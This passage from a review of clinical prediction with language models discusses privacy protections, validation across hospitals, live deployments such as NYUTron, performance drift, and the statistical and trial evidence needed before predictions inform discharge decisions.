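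These losses can affect predictions. If redaction deletes the name of a blood thinner, a readmission model has no sign of the bleeding risk. An LLM may also fill the gap with false information, as GPT-4 did in Williams and colleagues' emergency summaries. If a hospital tests a model on de-identified notes and then runs it on the originals, the test text also differs from the text the model will receive.

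Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a list of things to remove. Its purpose is to make a result almost equally likely whether or not any one record was included:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the procedure, such as training a model, x and x′ are two datasets that differ in one record, S is any set of possible results, and δ is a small allowance for failure. A lower ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, including a record can make a result at most about 1.11 times as likely, apart from δ. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee gives almost no protection.

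The guarantee weakens when a patient has many notes, because ε is multiplied by the number of notes. With 50 notes, an ε of 0.1 per note becomes 5 for the patient, and the factor rises from 1.11 to 148. This is a serious limitation for hospital records because the sickest patients have the most notes.

Developers can reduce leakage during training by limiting how much each example can change the model and adding random noise. When Jagannatha and colleagues did this, leakage fell below 1% for most of their models, which still got better at clinical language. Part of the protection came from the limit alone, since a version with practically no noise leaked at most about 2% in attacks on single passages. They didn't test whether predictions of readmission or death would become less accurate.

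Adding noise to the notes themselves harms a model's performance far more. Miranda and colleagues replaced words in 102 Dutch intensive-care notes with randomly chosen similar ones, then trained a model on the result to recognise drugs and disorders. Its F1 score was 0.91 with the original notes, but at best 0.48 with noise alone, and that was at an ε of 1,024, which is too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee. Redaction by an LLM did not lower the score, but even GPT-4o, which leaked least, missed 310 of 879 identifiers. Redacting with an LLM and then adding noise could keep leakage below 10%, but the best score with that combination was only 0.45.

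Limiting access protects patients without changing the notes. Jiang and colleagues propose vetting access to riskier data more strictly, having outsiders conduct regular audits, and handling models trained on de-identified notes as carefully as the notes themselves. A hospital can show staff a prediction system's risk scores while blocking direct queries to the model. Showing broad risk bands instead of exact probabilities should also make membership inference harder, although it gives staff less information for deciding which patients to call first.

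Restricting access means fewer people can check the work. The NYU and Texas notes are not available to other researchers, so nobody outside those hospitals can repeat either study on the same data.

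## Tests at several hospitals and in live use

Most of the results so far come from single hospitals and from patients whose outcomes were already recorded. A hospital considering a prediction system needs to know whether it works on notes from hospitals other than the one where it was developed, and on patients who are still on the ward. There is less evidence on both points, and much of it comes from New York.

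### Emergency returns in New York and Nashville

Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 emergency visits at random from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York and 10,000 from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, all between January 2022 and August 2025. Every patient went home, but 1,247 of the Weill Cornell visits and 106 of the Vanderbilt visits were followed by a return and admission within nine days. The team used coded data and notes written during the visit, but not the discharge instructions.

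Both hospitals ran the two-stage pipeline, which uses an LLM's summary of each visit to make the prediction. Their purchasing and privacy rules allowed different commercial models, so Weill Cornell used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Vanderbilt used GPT-5 mini. Both also ran Qwen3-8B, a small openly available model. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

| Method | Weill Cornell | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
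| Logistic regression on coded data | 0.691 | 0.799 |
| CatBoost on coded data | 0.723 | 0.720 |
| Commercial LLM, no past cases in the prompt | 0.703 | 0.789 |
| Commercial LLM, three past cases of each outcome | 0.746 | 0.758 |
| Qwen3-8B, best setting | 0.713 | 0.730 |

At Weill Cornell, Gemini with past cases in its prompt beat the best conventional model by 0.023 (p = 0.044). At Vanderbilt, logistic regression and the best LLM setting did not differ significantly. Liu and colleagues conclude that an LLM is worth adding only where a hospital's coded data leave much of the risk unexplained, and they advise hospitals to test a simple model on coded data first. This is good advice whatever explains the difference between the sites, because the simple models took under three minutes to train and run on an ordinary processor.

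Gemini's lead over CatBoost at Weill Cornell is fragile. Gemini did worse than CatBoost without past cases in its prompt, so its advantage depended on local records with known outcomes, which prompting is supposed to make unnecessary. The headline figures for the two models also appear to cover different sets of patients. On the 18,011 visits that both models scored, Gemini's AUROC was 0.743 and CatBoost's was 0.724. If the uncertainty is the same as in the main comparison, the p-value for this smaller gap is about 0.09. The reported result also comes from the best of four settings, three past cases of each outcome, which inflates it slightly.

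The two models caught partly different patients. Of the 231 returns in the shared set, CatBoost flagged 172 and Gemini 164, and both missed the same 29. These counts depend on each model's cut-off, and the team chose CatBoost's cut-off using the evaluation data. Of the 38 patients whom only CatBoost caught, Gemini had rated about 25 as low severity, so an error in the first step may have carried through to its answer. Flagging every patient whom either model flagged would have caught 202 of the 231 returns, but with more false alarms.

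The Vanderbilt result is much less certain than it looks. The conventional models trained on 80% of the visits, which left only about 20 of the 106 returns for testing. The 95% interval for the AUROC difference (GPT-5 mini minus logistic regression) runs from −0.176 to 0.068, so the LLM could be far worse than logistic regression or somewhat better. The interval's midpoint is −0.054, whereas the headline AUROCs differ by only 0.010, so the LLM probably trailed by more than that on the same patients.

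Liu and colleagues suspect that Vanderbilt's coded data contain more of the relevant information. The evidence for this comes almost entirely from logistic regression. CatBoost scored about the same at both hospitals, and a third conventional method scored lower at Vanderbilt (0.635) than at the other hospital (0.674). Qwen3-8B, the only LLM that both hospitals ran, scored below the best conventional model at each. The change of commercial model could therefore explain some of the contrast, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not demonstrated their explanation.

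The study calls the Vanderbilt part an external validation, but each hospital used its own LLM, past cases and locally trained baselines. The study therefore tests whether a method works at a second hospital, not whether a finished system does.

A rule-based check at Weill Cornell found at least one unsupported fact in 24.2% of Gemini's summaries and 21.7% of Qwen's. Most of the unsupported facts were medical conditions. Nobody ran the check at Vanderbilt, and it can't detect a wrong severity rating or an invented account of events. The team also didn't test whether correcting the facts would have changed any predictions.

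The best Gemini setting processed about 17,600 tokens per visit, or 1.76 billion for 100,000 visits. Liu and colleagues report that the improvement required about 56,300 tokens per visit, but that total covers all four settings, and a hospital would run only one. About one visit in 80 led to a return, so the best setting used roughly 1.4 million tokens for each returning patient. The delay of 1.4 seconds per visit is unlikely to be a problem. Running Qwen3-8B locally avoids Gemini's fees but took 92 hours on one graphics card for 100,000 visits. The team did not measure calibration, so the results support using the predictions to rank patients by risk but don't show whether about 5% of patients given a 5% risk actually return.

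### NYUTron on live patients

NYUTron is several generations old, but its developers tested it more thoroughly than most. Jiang and colleagues compared its predictions of readmission with those of six physicians on 20 discharge summaries, 11 of them from patients who returned within 30 days. NYUTron identified 9 of the 11 and the median physician identified half, a difference of three or four patients. Each wrongly flagged one of the other nine patients. More than half of the patients in the sample returned, compared with about one in nine on the wards, so a doctor who expected the normal rate would have flagged too few.

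From January to April 2022, the team tested NYUTron in live use. The software processed each discharge note as the doctor signed it, and the trial did not alter anyone's care. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 were followed by a return to the hospital. NYUTron flagged 2,692 of those (a sensitivity of 82.3%), with a positive predictive value of 20.6% and an AUROC of 0.787.

These figures imply about 13,100 flags, or 45% of everyone who went home. Among patients who did not return, the false alarm rate was 40%, compared with 11% in the comparison with physicians. A hospital could not give special attention to nearly half of its discharged patients, so it would need a higher cut-off and would then miss more of the patients who return.

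Six physicians then reviewed 100 of the readmissions that NYUTron had correctly predicted. They judged 61 to be unplanned and 27 to have been preventable at the time of discharge. If 27% of all the correctly predicted readmissions were preventable, then about one in 18 of NYUTron's flags marked a preventable readmission. With a sample of 100, the true share could easily be nine percentage points above or below 27%. The reviewers also knew that each patient had come back, which makes it easier to see what somebody should have done. They reviewed only readmissions that NYUTron had predicted, so nobody knows how many preventable ones it missed.

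NYUTron gave planned readmissions an average probability of 82% and unplanned ones 32%. A nurse who worked down the list from the highest score would start with many patients whom the hospital already expected back. Scheduled returns are easy to predict, and predicting them doesn't help prevent readmissions. The simplest remedy would be to retrain the model without counting planned readmissions in the outcome.

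The test had a single arm, meaning that every patient got the same treatment. It showed that the software could run at the pace of a working hospital and that its ranking remained accurate for new patients. It could not show whether doctors would have acted on the flags, whether acting would have kept anyone out of hospital, or what other patients would have lost while staff dealt with 10,000 false alarms. Jiang and colleagues wrote that the final test had to be randomised trials of interventions tied to the predictions, which they were planning at NYU.

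### The same model at four hospitals

A follow-up study by Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, shows that average performance can hide large differences. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained NYUTron model to predict readmission from admission notes, which are available days earlier than discharge notes but contain less about the stay. They trained one model on notes from four hospitals in the same health system and tested it on new patients from the following six months. They then fine-tuned a separate version for each hospital on its own notes.

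| Hospital | Training notes | AUROC, shared model | AUROC, local version | Calibration error, shared model | Calibration error, local version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

At Hospital 4, the shared model's calibration error (the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency) was 42 percentage points, and its ranking was close to chance. If Hospital 4 supplied the same share of test notes as of training notes, it had about 440 test notes, with about 63 readmissions. The 95% interval for the model's AUROC there would then be roughly 0.43 to 0.59, which is wide but still well below its AUROC at Hospital 1.

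On notes drawn at random from the training period, the same model had an AUROC of 0.709 at Hospital 4. A manager who tested it that way would have approved it. The passage of time may not be the only reason for the sharp drop in the later test. That test used only new patients, while the random one could include a second stay by a patient whose first stay was in the training data.

Local fine-tuning helped the two small hospitals and improved calibration at three of the four. Adding about 100,000 similar notes from the other hospitals did not help, and the AUROC for later patients at Hospital 4 was 0.500. Evidently a few thousand of a hospital's own notes can help more than a large number from other hospitals, although even the locally fine-tuned model at Hospital 4 was too weak to use.

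Rahman and colleagues also found large differences in AUROC between patient groups. It was 0.808 for adults aged 18 to 35 and 0.648 for those over 60, even though the older group supplied about half of the training notes. It fell from 0.748 for patients with the fewest long-term illnesses to 0.581 for those with the most. It was 0.652 for patients with government insurance and 0.764 for those with private insurance. Age probably explains some of that gap, because government insurance includes Medicare, the scheme for people over 65.

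Part of the fall in AUROC comes from losing easy comparisons. In a mixed population, a model gets many pairs right just by ranking a frail 80-year-old as higher risk than a healthy 25-year-old, but there are no such pairs within one age group. Hospitals most want predictions for old and chronically ill patients, and staff who can make only a limited number of follow-up calls have to choose among them. An AUROC calculated over all discharges overstates how much the model would help those staff.

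### Predicting who needs a nursing facility

NYU Langone has since put a different kind of system into live use, which predicts at admission whether a patient will go home from the hospital or to a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and rehabilitation. NYU Langone Health's *Faster Discharge Planning Has Potential to Reduce Patient Stress* describes the method. One model extracts seven risk factors, such as living situation and ability to manage daily tasks, from the admitting doctor's history and physical note, and organises them into a "risk snapshot" that is 94% shorter than the note. A second model makes the prediction. The team trained nine candidates for the second model on data from 3,000 patients and tested them on 1,000.

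The snapshots gave better predictions than the full notes, but according to NYU Langone Health, nearly all of the full notes were too long for the models to process. The snapshots may have led to better predictions because they were short enough to process, rather than because summaries are better than the originals. A model that can process full notes might predict better from them than from the snapshots.

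Nurse case managers who saw the snapshots without the predictions largely agreed with the best model. They were 13.5 times more likely to judge that a patient needed a facility when the model's score was high. This agreement shows that the snapshots support the predictions, but not that the snapshots are complete, since any fact the first model left out would also have been missing for the nurses.

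A later account from NYU Langone reports that the most predictive terms were "nursing home" and "SAR", short for subacute rehabilitation. A patient who came from a nursing home will often go back to one, and the ward staff probably know that on the first day. The best model was also probably only slightly more accurate than always answering "home". Neither account reports how well the model does among patients who lived at home before they fell ill, which is the test that matters for planning.

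The tool is now an option in the hospital's record system for internal medicine patients. The hospital made each prediction expire after five days so that staff would not rely on outdated information, a sensible safeguard that any system based on admission notes could copy. The team says its next version, which also uses emergency, physiotherapy and wound-care notes, predicts more accurately. William Small, who led the study, hopes for a randomised trial in which the system shows the prediction for some patients and hides it for others. Until then, the evidence for the tool consists of its accuracy on past patients and the nurses' agreement.

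### Live systems that retrieve and extract

Other hospitals use LLMs on live notes to find, summarise or extract information already in the record, not to predict outcomes. Prediction pipelines depend on the same steps, but success at these steps is not evidence that a forecast would be accurate. A clinician can immediately check an extracted detail such as "no stable housing" against the note, which is not possible with a forecast.

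Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, runs one of the better documented systems. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant built on the openly available model Qwen3-235B. The assistant runs on the hospital's own computers and answers questions about a patient from up to 20 internal documents. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened it to all staff. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it. More than 60% were requests to find a specific fact or summarise the record, and 11% were requests for help with a clinical decision.

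Users rated a smaller share of answers as the system spread. Physicians in the pilot rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. After the wider release, users gave 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of answers, and 100 of them were negative. With so few answers rated, the number of bad answers could be much higher than 100. For example, if 5% of the replies to the 20,225 messages had contained an error, users would have reported at most a tenth of those roughly 1,000 replies.

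Individual ratings are also hard to interpret. In the pilot, one thumbs-up came with a complaint that the assistant had misreported an eye operation. The only reported hallucination was a statement that doctors were considering palliative care, which was not in the notes but which the doctor confirmed was true. Griot and colleagues conclude that voluntary ratings are not enough and suggest checking a random sample of conversations or using a second model to look for unsafe answers.

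Two errors from the pilot would matter more in a prediction system. The assistant could not find pathology results because the software had not indexed them correctly. A physician noticed that the results were missing from an answer about a patient, but a readmission score calculated without the pathology report would not show that the report was missing. The assistant also retrieved the right facts for a bleeding-risk score but misapplied the scoring rules, for example by failing to recognise that one item referred to active bleeding.

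Zuckerberg San Francisco General, a public hospital, uses an LLM to find patients' social needs, such as housing and food. The hospital wanted one because its 23 inpatient social workers spent more than 300 hours a week searching charts for these needs before they met their patients (Kothari, Vossler and colleagues, 2025, *When the Domain Expert Has No Time*). The first version used GPT-4o to fill in 15 separate items, each with supporting quotations from the notes.

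The model agreed with human annotators 89% of the time on 85 notes, the same rate at which the annotators agreed with each other. Agreement was lower on the patient's contacts (72%) and the reason for calling in a social worker (65%). An LLM judge had scored those two items at 99% and 92%, so a team that relied on automated checking would have missed the problem. Data scientists and clinical researchers annotated the notes because the social workers had no time. Only about nine notes had more than one annotator, so the agreement rate between annotators is a rough estimate.

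The team also replaced a planned item on violence between partners or family members with a broader item on safety concerns, because the annotators lacked the professional judgement to check the original. The change made the output easier to verify but less specific, so a prediction model that used it could not distinguish a dangerous home from a minor worry.

Raths (2026) reports in *Deploying an AI-Based Social Needs Extraction Engine* that the system covered 22 kinds of need by December 2026. Social workers review its assessments and the services it suggests before any recommendation reaches a patient. The team is developing a way to find out whether referrals lead to help. The agreement rates that Kothari and colleagues published cover the 15 items of the earlier version, so they don't measure agreement across all 22.

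### How performance changes after launch

A model can become less accurate over time even if nobody changes it. NYUTron predicted readmission with an AUROC of 0.841 on notes drawn at random from the same years as its training data, 0.802 on notes from the following months, and 0.787 in the live test. The first drop is partly because the random test was easier and inflated the initial estimate. A conventional model using coded data also did worse on later patients, but the language models seemed more sensitive to the change.

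Changes in how staff write notes are one likely reason a model's performance varies. NYUTron's average AUROC across nine years was second lowest in July, when new doctors start work, and varied most in that month. Jiang and colleagues suspect the newcomers' notes differ from those of experienced staff, but say they need more years of data to be sure.

Rahman and colleagues measured how unfamiliar the later notes were by hiding words and having the model predict them. This measure is called perplexity, and a value of 3 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely words. Median perplexity rose from between 2.1 and 2.4 on the random test notes to about 3.0 on the later ones. It rose at all four hospitals, but the AUROC fell sharply at only one, so an alarm based on perplexity would have gone off at all four without showing where the predictions had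 failed.

A new note template can harm predictions more directly. If a hospital introduced an AI scribe that opened every note with a long history, the details about frailty and home circumstances could fall past NYUTron's 512-token limit. The model would then make its prediction without those details, even though the notes were fuller than before.

A model's overall accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. NYUTron's AUROC was 0.901 for neurology patients and 0.680 for general internal medicine patients, so its overall accuracy would fall if the hospital admitted more internal medicine patients, even if its accuracy in each department stayed the same. A change in the readmission rate can also worsen calibration.

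The provider of a prompted LLM may replace or withdraw the version that a hospital tested. In Liu and colleagues' pipeline at Weill Cornell, switching from Gemini to Qwen3-8B lowered the best AUROC from 0.746 to 0.713, a bigger loss than Gemini's lead over CatBoost. Switching to a newer, better model can also cause problems. If a hospital phones every patient who scores above 15%, and an update adds five percentage points to every score, the AUROC stays the same but the hospital will also phone patients who used to score between 10% and 15%.

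The Brussels hospital tests each new model on medical exam questions and its own standard tasks, then has a group of physicians use it for a fixed period before deciding whether to release it to everyone. It also records which version produced each answer. This procedure suits an assistant whose answers physicians can judge. But users of a risk score would not notice a shift of five points, so a hospital would have to run the old and new versions on the same patients and compare the scores.

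### When staff act on a prediction

A model is harder to judge when staff act on its predictions, because their actions can change the outcome. In an invented example, a hospital discharges 1,000 patients and a model flags 200 of them as likely to return. Without any intervention, 40 of the flagged patients and 40 of the others would return. The hospital phones all 200 flagged patients, and the calls prevent 10 of the 40 returns expected among them.

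| | No calls | Calls to flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who return | 40 of 200 | 30 of 200 |
| Other patients who return | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 43% |
| AUROC of the flag | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The programme has kept ten people out of hospital, but every measure of the model has got worse. If the calls had kept every flagged patient from returning, the positive predictive value would have been zero. A manager who saw only these figures might switch off the system even though it works.

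Retraining can make this worse. If the developers update the model on the new outcomes, it learns that these patients return to the hospital less often than before, but the data don't show that the phone calls were the reason. The model then gives similar patients lower scores, so they stop getting calls and their risk rises again. Recording who received a call helps, but nurses may also have tried harder with the patients who worried them most, and the records may not show that.

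Other predictions help cause the outcome they predict. Staff partly decide whether a patient is discharged to a nursing facility. If a high score leads a case manager to book a place on the second day, the patient is more likely to go there, and the prediction then counts as correct even if the patient could have managed at home with some help. A prediction of death could similarly contribute to the death by influencing a decision to stop treatment, and in both cases measured accuracy would rise as the harm increased.

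Hiding the prediction for a random group of patients deals with both problems. Outcomes in that group show how accurate the model is when nobody acts on its predictions, and comparing them with outcomes in the other group shows whether acting helps. The trial that Small hopes for at NYU would do this. Neither NYU account includes such a comparison, and neither does the Brussels paper, which by design collected no patient outcomes. The lack of reported harm is therefore weak evidence that these systems are safe.

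There is randomised evidence on LLMs in care, but for a different task. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in Kenya to work with or without help from an LLM in the medical record system. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The reviewers found no sign of harm. Even with 9,691 patients, the trial could not show whether there was a modest benefit, largely because treatment failed so rarely. Readmission within 30 days at NYU was more than five times as common as treatment failure in the Kenyan trial, so a trial there could detect an effect of the same relative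 size with far fewer patients.

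## What must be shown before a prediction informs a discharge

A hospital that wants predictions to inform discharges has to gather much of the evidence itself, because a model's accuracy may not carry over to another hospital or another version. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least time and money, since a system that fails one of them need not go on to the rest. The first few need only archived records and some staff time, while a controlled trial can take a year or more.

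| Step | Failure it can catch |
|---|---|
| Define the decision, the user and the time of prediction | A score that nobody on the ward needs, or that arrives too late |
| Compare the system with a simple model on coded data | An expensive system that adds nothing |
| Replay old records as they stood at that time | Temporal leakage, and accuracy that comes from plans staff had already made |
| Check the model's facts against the chart | Inventions, omissions and misreadings |
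| Test calibration and subgroups on local patients | Risks that run too high or too low, and groups the model ranks badly |
| Run a silent trial | Missing data, late scores, notes in an unexpected format |
| Compare patient outcomes in a controlled trial | Accurate predictions that help nobody or do harm |
| Monitor, and retest after any change of model or prompt | Decline after launch, and shifts in the scores |

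### The question and the baseline

Yang and colleagues ask developers to specify the patients, the stage of care, the outcome, how far ahead the model predicts and how often it updates. For a discharge tool, one sentence can cover all of this: at 4 p.m. on the day before a planned discharge, the ward pharmacist gets each patient's risk of an unplanned return within 30 days and decides whom to see before they leave. The model therefore can't use a summary signed the next day, and a return for scheduled chemotherapy doesn't count toward the outcome. The number of useful flags is also limited to the number of patients a pharmacist can see in an afternoon. If a surgeon used the same score to decide whether a patient should leave at all, that use would need its own tests.

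The next step is to test whether a simpler model does as well as the language model, as logistic regression on coded data did at Vanderbilt. Adding notes can make a conventional model worse. When Liu and colleagues converted the notes to numbers and added them to the coded data in a CatBoost model, its AUROC fell from 0.723 to 0.666 in New York but rose from 0.720 to 0.765 in Nashville.

It is also worth trying an even simpler baseline that uses only administrative data and records of staff activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes. Yang and colleagues cite research, covering about 42.9 million hospital stays, in which such models came close to the published accuracy of models that used the full record. An LLM that only matches this baseline may be detecting how much attention staff are already giving a patient.

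### Replaying the record and checking the facts

In a replay, the team rebuilds what a user could have seen about each past patient at the moment of prediction. Filtering by date isn't enough, because an archive may keep only the final version of a note, including anything the doctor added after that moment. Yang and colleagues make the same point about medical tests, since staff may collect a sample, produce the result and release it to the record hours apart. A hospital without old versions of its notes can start saving a copy every afternoon and run the replay a few months later.

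The replay should include a second run on notes written before a discharge plan is first mentioned, to show how much of the accuracy depends on that plan.

Clinicians then compare the model's facts with the chart for a random sample of patients, including those whose predictions were right. If they find no serious errors in 100 charts, the true error rate could still be about 3%, because a 3% rate would produce such a sample about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 charts. If reviewers find errors, the team should correct the facts and rerun the predictions to see whether the errors changed them.

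### How many patients a local test needs

Under a widely used rule, an external validation study needs at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. The rule comes from simulations by Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues (2005), in *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies of predictive logistic regression models*. At the 1.25% return rate in Liu and colleagues' New York sample, a study needs 8,000 discharges to include 100 returns. At a rate of 15%, it needs about 670.

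A hundred events still leave a wide margin of error. For a model with an AUROC of 0.75, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.69 to 0.81 in both tests. The 7,330 extra patients in the test with the rarer outcome add almost no precision because almost none of them returned.

Newer methods begin with the precision the hospital wants. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model with a binary outcome*, work out the number of patients needed to measure calibration, AUROC and net benefit, then take the largest. One part of the calculation concerns the ratio of observed to predicted returns:

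n = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

Here φ is the share of patients who return, and SE is the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio. For a well-calibrated model, an interval of about 0.9 to 1.1 requires an SE of 0.051. That takes about 2,180 discharges (roughly 330 returns) at a 15% return rate and about 30,400 discharges (roughly 380 returns) at 1.25%, well above what the old rule requires.

These numbers apply to each group of patients the hospital wants to check. If one patient in ten needs an interpreter and 15% of those patients return, the hospital needs about 6,700 discharges to collect 100 returns in that group. Small hospitals will not reach that number for every group. They can pool results with similar hospitals, or at least publish the interval for each group, so that nobody mistakes a lack of data for equal performance.

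Local tests can overturn a developer's figures. For the early Epic sepsis model, the developer reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, while outside researchers found 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, according to Yang and colleagues. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. A hospital can fit two numbers, a and b, to its own outcomes:

log[p′ / (1 − p′)] = a + b × log[p / (1 − p)]

The model's original probability is p, and the corrected one is p′. Changing a moves all the risks up or down, and changing b spreads them out or pulls them together. As long as b is positive, the correction doesn't change how patients are ranked by risk, so it could not have raised the NYU model's AUROC at the hospital where the model scored 0.51. The team also has to test the corrected risks on patients whose outcomes it did not use to fit a and b.

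### Whether the flags are worth acting on

AUROC and calibration don't show whether acting on the predictions would do more good than harm. Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced in *Decision curve analysis*, combines correct flags and false alarms in one number:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms, and n the number of patients. The threshold p is the lowest risk at which staff would be willing to act.

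Suppose 150 of 1,000 discharged patients return. The model flags 300 patients, of whom 90 return and 210 are false alarms. If the threshold p is 20%, then p/(1 − p) is 0.25, and the model's net benefit is 0.09 − 0.21 × 0.25 = 0.0375. Flagging everyone would score 0.15 − 0.85 × 0.25 = −0.0625, and flagging no one would score 0, so using the model is the best of the three policies at this threshold. Its score is equivalent to finding 37.5 returning patients per 1,000 with no false alarms.

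The answer depends on p. The table keeps the same 300 flags throughout, although in practice a lower threshold would produce more of them.

| p | False alarms that staff would accept per correct flag | Net benefit, model | Net benefit, flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.079 | 0.105 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.067 | 0.056 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.0375 | −0.0625 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0 | −0.214 |

The model is useful only if the lowest risk at which the hospital would act is between about 8.6% and 30%, the model's positive predictive value. With a lower threshold, the hospital would do better to act for every patient, and with a higher one, to act for nobody.

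Choosing the threshold p is a judgement about what patients gain and lose. A phone call takes a few minutes of a patient's time, so a threshold of 5% or 10% may be reasonable. The threshold for an extra night in hospital should be much higher, because the stay exposes the patient to infection, lost sleep and perhaps a bill, and takes a bed from someone in the emergency department. Patients will also differ in the risk they accept: a man who lives alone may want the extra night at a 15% risk, while a woman with a sick husband at home may refuse it at 40%. The hospital should agree on a range of thresholds with patients and staff before anyone sees the results, because afterwards someone could easily pick a value of p that favours the model.

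Staff might want to be 95% sure before they act on a prediction that a patient is safe to go home. At p = 95%, p/(1 − p) is 19, so one patient sent home too early cancels out 19 correct predictions.

Net benefit also assumes that acting on a correct flag helps, and only a trial can show whether it does. If the phone calls prevent nothing, the true benefit is zero or worse, even if the formula gives a positive value.

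### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the finished system makes predictions about current patients, but the staff who treat them don't see its output. Albu and colleagues explain, for structured data, that the live software has to extract and prepare the data exactly as the developers did when they built the model. This can go wrong in more ways with notes. For example, a department may store its notes in a different place, or an indexing fault may hide some of them, as one did with pathology results in Brussels. Testing on tidy archived records can miss such faults.

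The team should save the exact input, the score, the time, and the model and prompt versions for every patient. It can then count how often the model gave no answer and how often the score arrived after the patient had left. A hospital with 500 discharges a month and a 15% return rate would need a little over four months to reach the 2,180 patients calculated above, then another month to record the last outcomes.

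A silent trial is also a good time to ask the discharging doctors to estimate each patient's risk, without showing them the model's prediction or giving the model their estimates. If the model can't separate higher-risk from lower-risk patients among those to whom doctors gave the same estimate, its predictions add little to the doctors' own. Someone outside the treating team also needs authority to tell the team about the model's output during the trial, for example if its summary includes a critical test result that everybody missed.

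### The controlled trial

A trial compares patients whose staff see the prediction with similar patients whose staff do not. The simplest design assigns individual patients at random. Its weakness is that the same nurses treat both groups and may start giving everyone the extra attention that flagged patients get, which hides the effect. Assigning whole wards or hospitals avoids this but needs more patients, because patients on one ward resemble each other. The required number grows by a factor of:

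1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients per ward, and the ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how alike outcomes are among patients in the same ward. With 200 patients per ward and an ICC of 0.01, the trial needs about three times as many patients as one that randomizes patients individually.

Randomising only the patients whom the model flags can save a lot of time. In the earlier example, 30% of the 300 flagged patients returned. If the pharmacist's visits lowered that to 25%, a trial with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power would need about 1,250 flagged patients in each group, and some 8,300 discharges to find them. If the trial instead randomised every discharged patient, the same effect would lower the overall return rate only from 15% to 13.5%, and the trial would need about 17,000 discharges. However, the larger trial can detect harm to patients who were not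 flagged and whom busy staff may have neglected.

The trial should measure time in hospital, deaths within 30 days and emergency visits without admission, as well as readmissions. A patient who dies at home doesn't return to hospital, so deaths can make a readmission rate look better. Keeping patients in hospital until the risk has passed can do the same.

A positive result applies to the model, the display, the threshold and the visits together. A hospital that copies the model but has no pharmacist free to act on the flags can't expect the same benefit.

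### Monitoring after launch

Outcomes aren't known for a month, so the earliest warnings come from the model's inputs and scores. A sudden change in average note length, the share of patients flagged or the number of failed predictions can show up within days.

When outcomes arrive, staff have to allow for chance. If a well-calibrated model predicts 150 returns among 1,000 patients each month, the actual number will fall between about 128 and 172 in 95% of months. An alarm set at 160 would go off in roughly one month in five even if nothing were wrong. Because staff change the outcomes when they act on the scores, the hospital should continue to withhold predictions from staff for a small random group of patients, if it can do so ethically.

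Hospitals should retest predictions whenever the model, prompt, note template or summarising step changes. If the new version moves 60 of 1,000 recent patients across the cut-off, for example, clinicians can read those 60 charts, and the team can check calibration on patients whose outcomes it already has. A large change should go through another silent trial. Hospitals that rent a commercial model therefore need a contract that fixes the version and requires the provider to give notice before withdrawing it.

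### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Three published checklists, each for a different kind of study, help readers judge research on these systems. TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) has 27 items for studies that build or test a prediction model. The items cover where the data came from; how the team defined the outcome, chose the sample size and handled missing data; and how well the model performed, including its calibration and its results in different groups.

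TRIPOD-LLM (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to language models in 19 main items and 50 sub-items, some of which apply only to certain tasks. Researchers who follow it report details that the older checklists did not need, such as the exact model version, the prompts, the text generation settings, and how people judged the output. Nobody can repeat a test of a prompted model without these details.

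DECIDE-AI (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) is a reporting guideline for the first small studies of AI tools in live care. It covers who the users were and what training they had, how the tool fitted into their work, how often they followed its advice, and what errors and harms occurred.

A complete report doesn't make a model safe. A team could meet every item of TRIPOD+AI while describing a model that ranks patients no better than chance, because none of the checklists sets a minimum accuracy or an acceptable number of missed patients. The checklists let a hospital find such weaknesses before buying a model, but someone there still has to read the report and judge whether the model is good enough to use.

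### When US device rules apply

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is exempt if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency applies these conditions.

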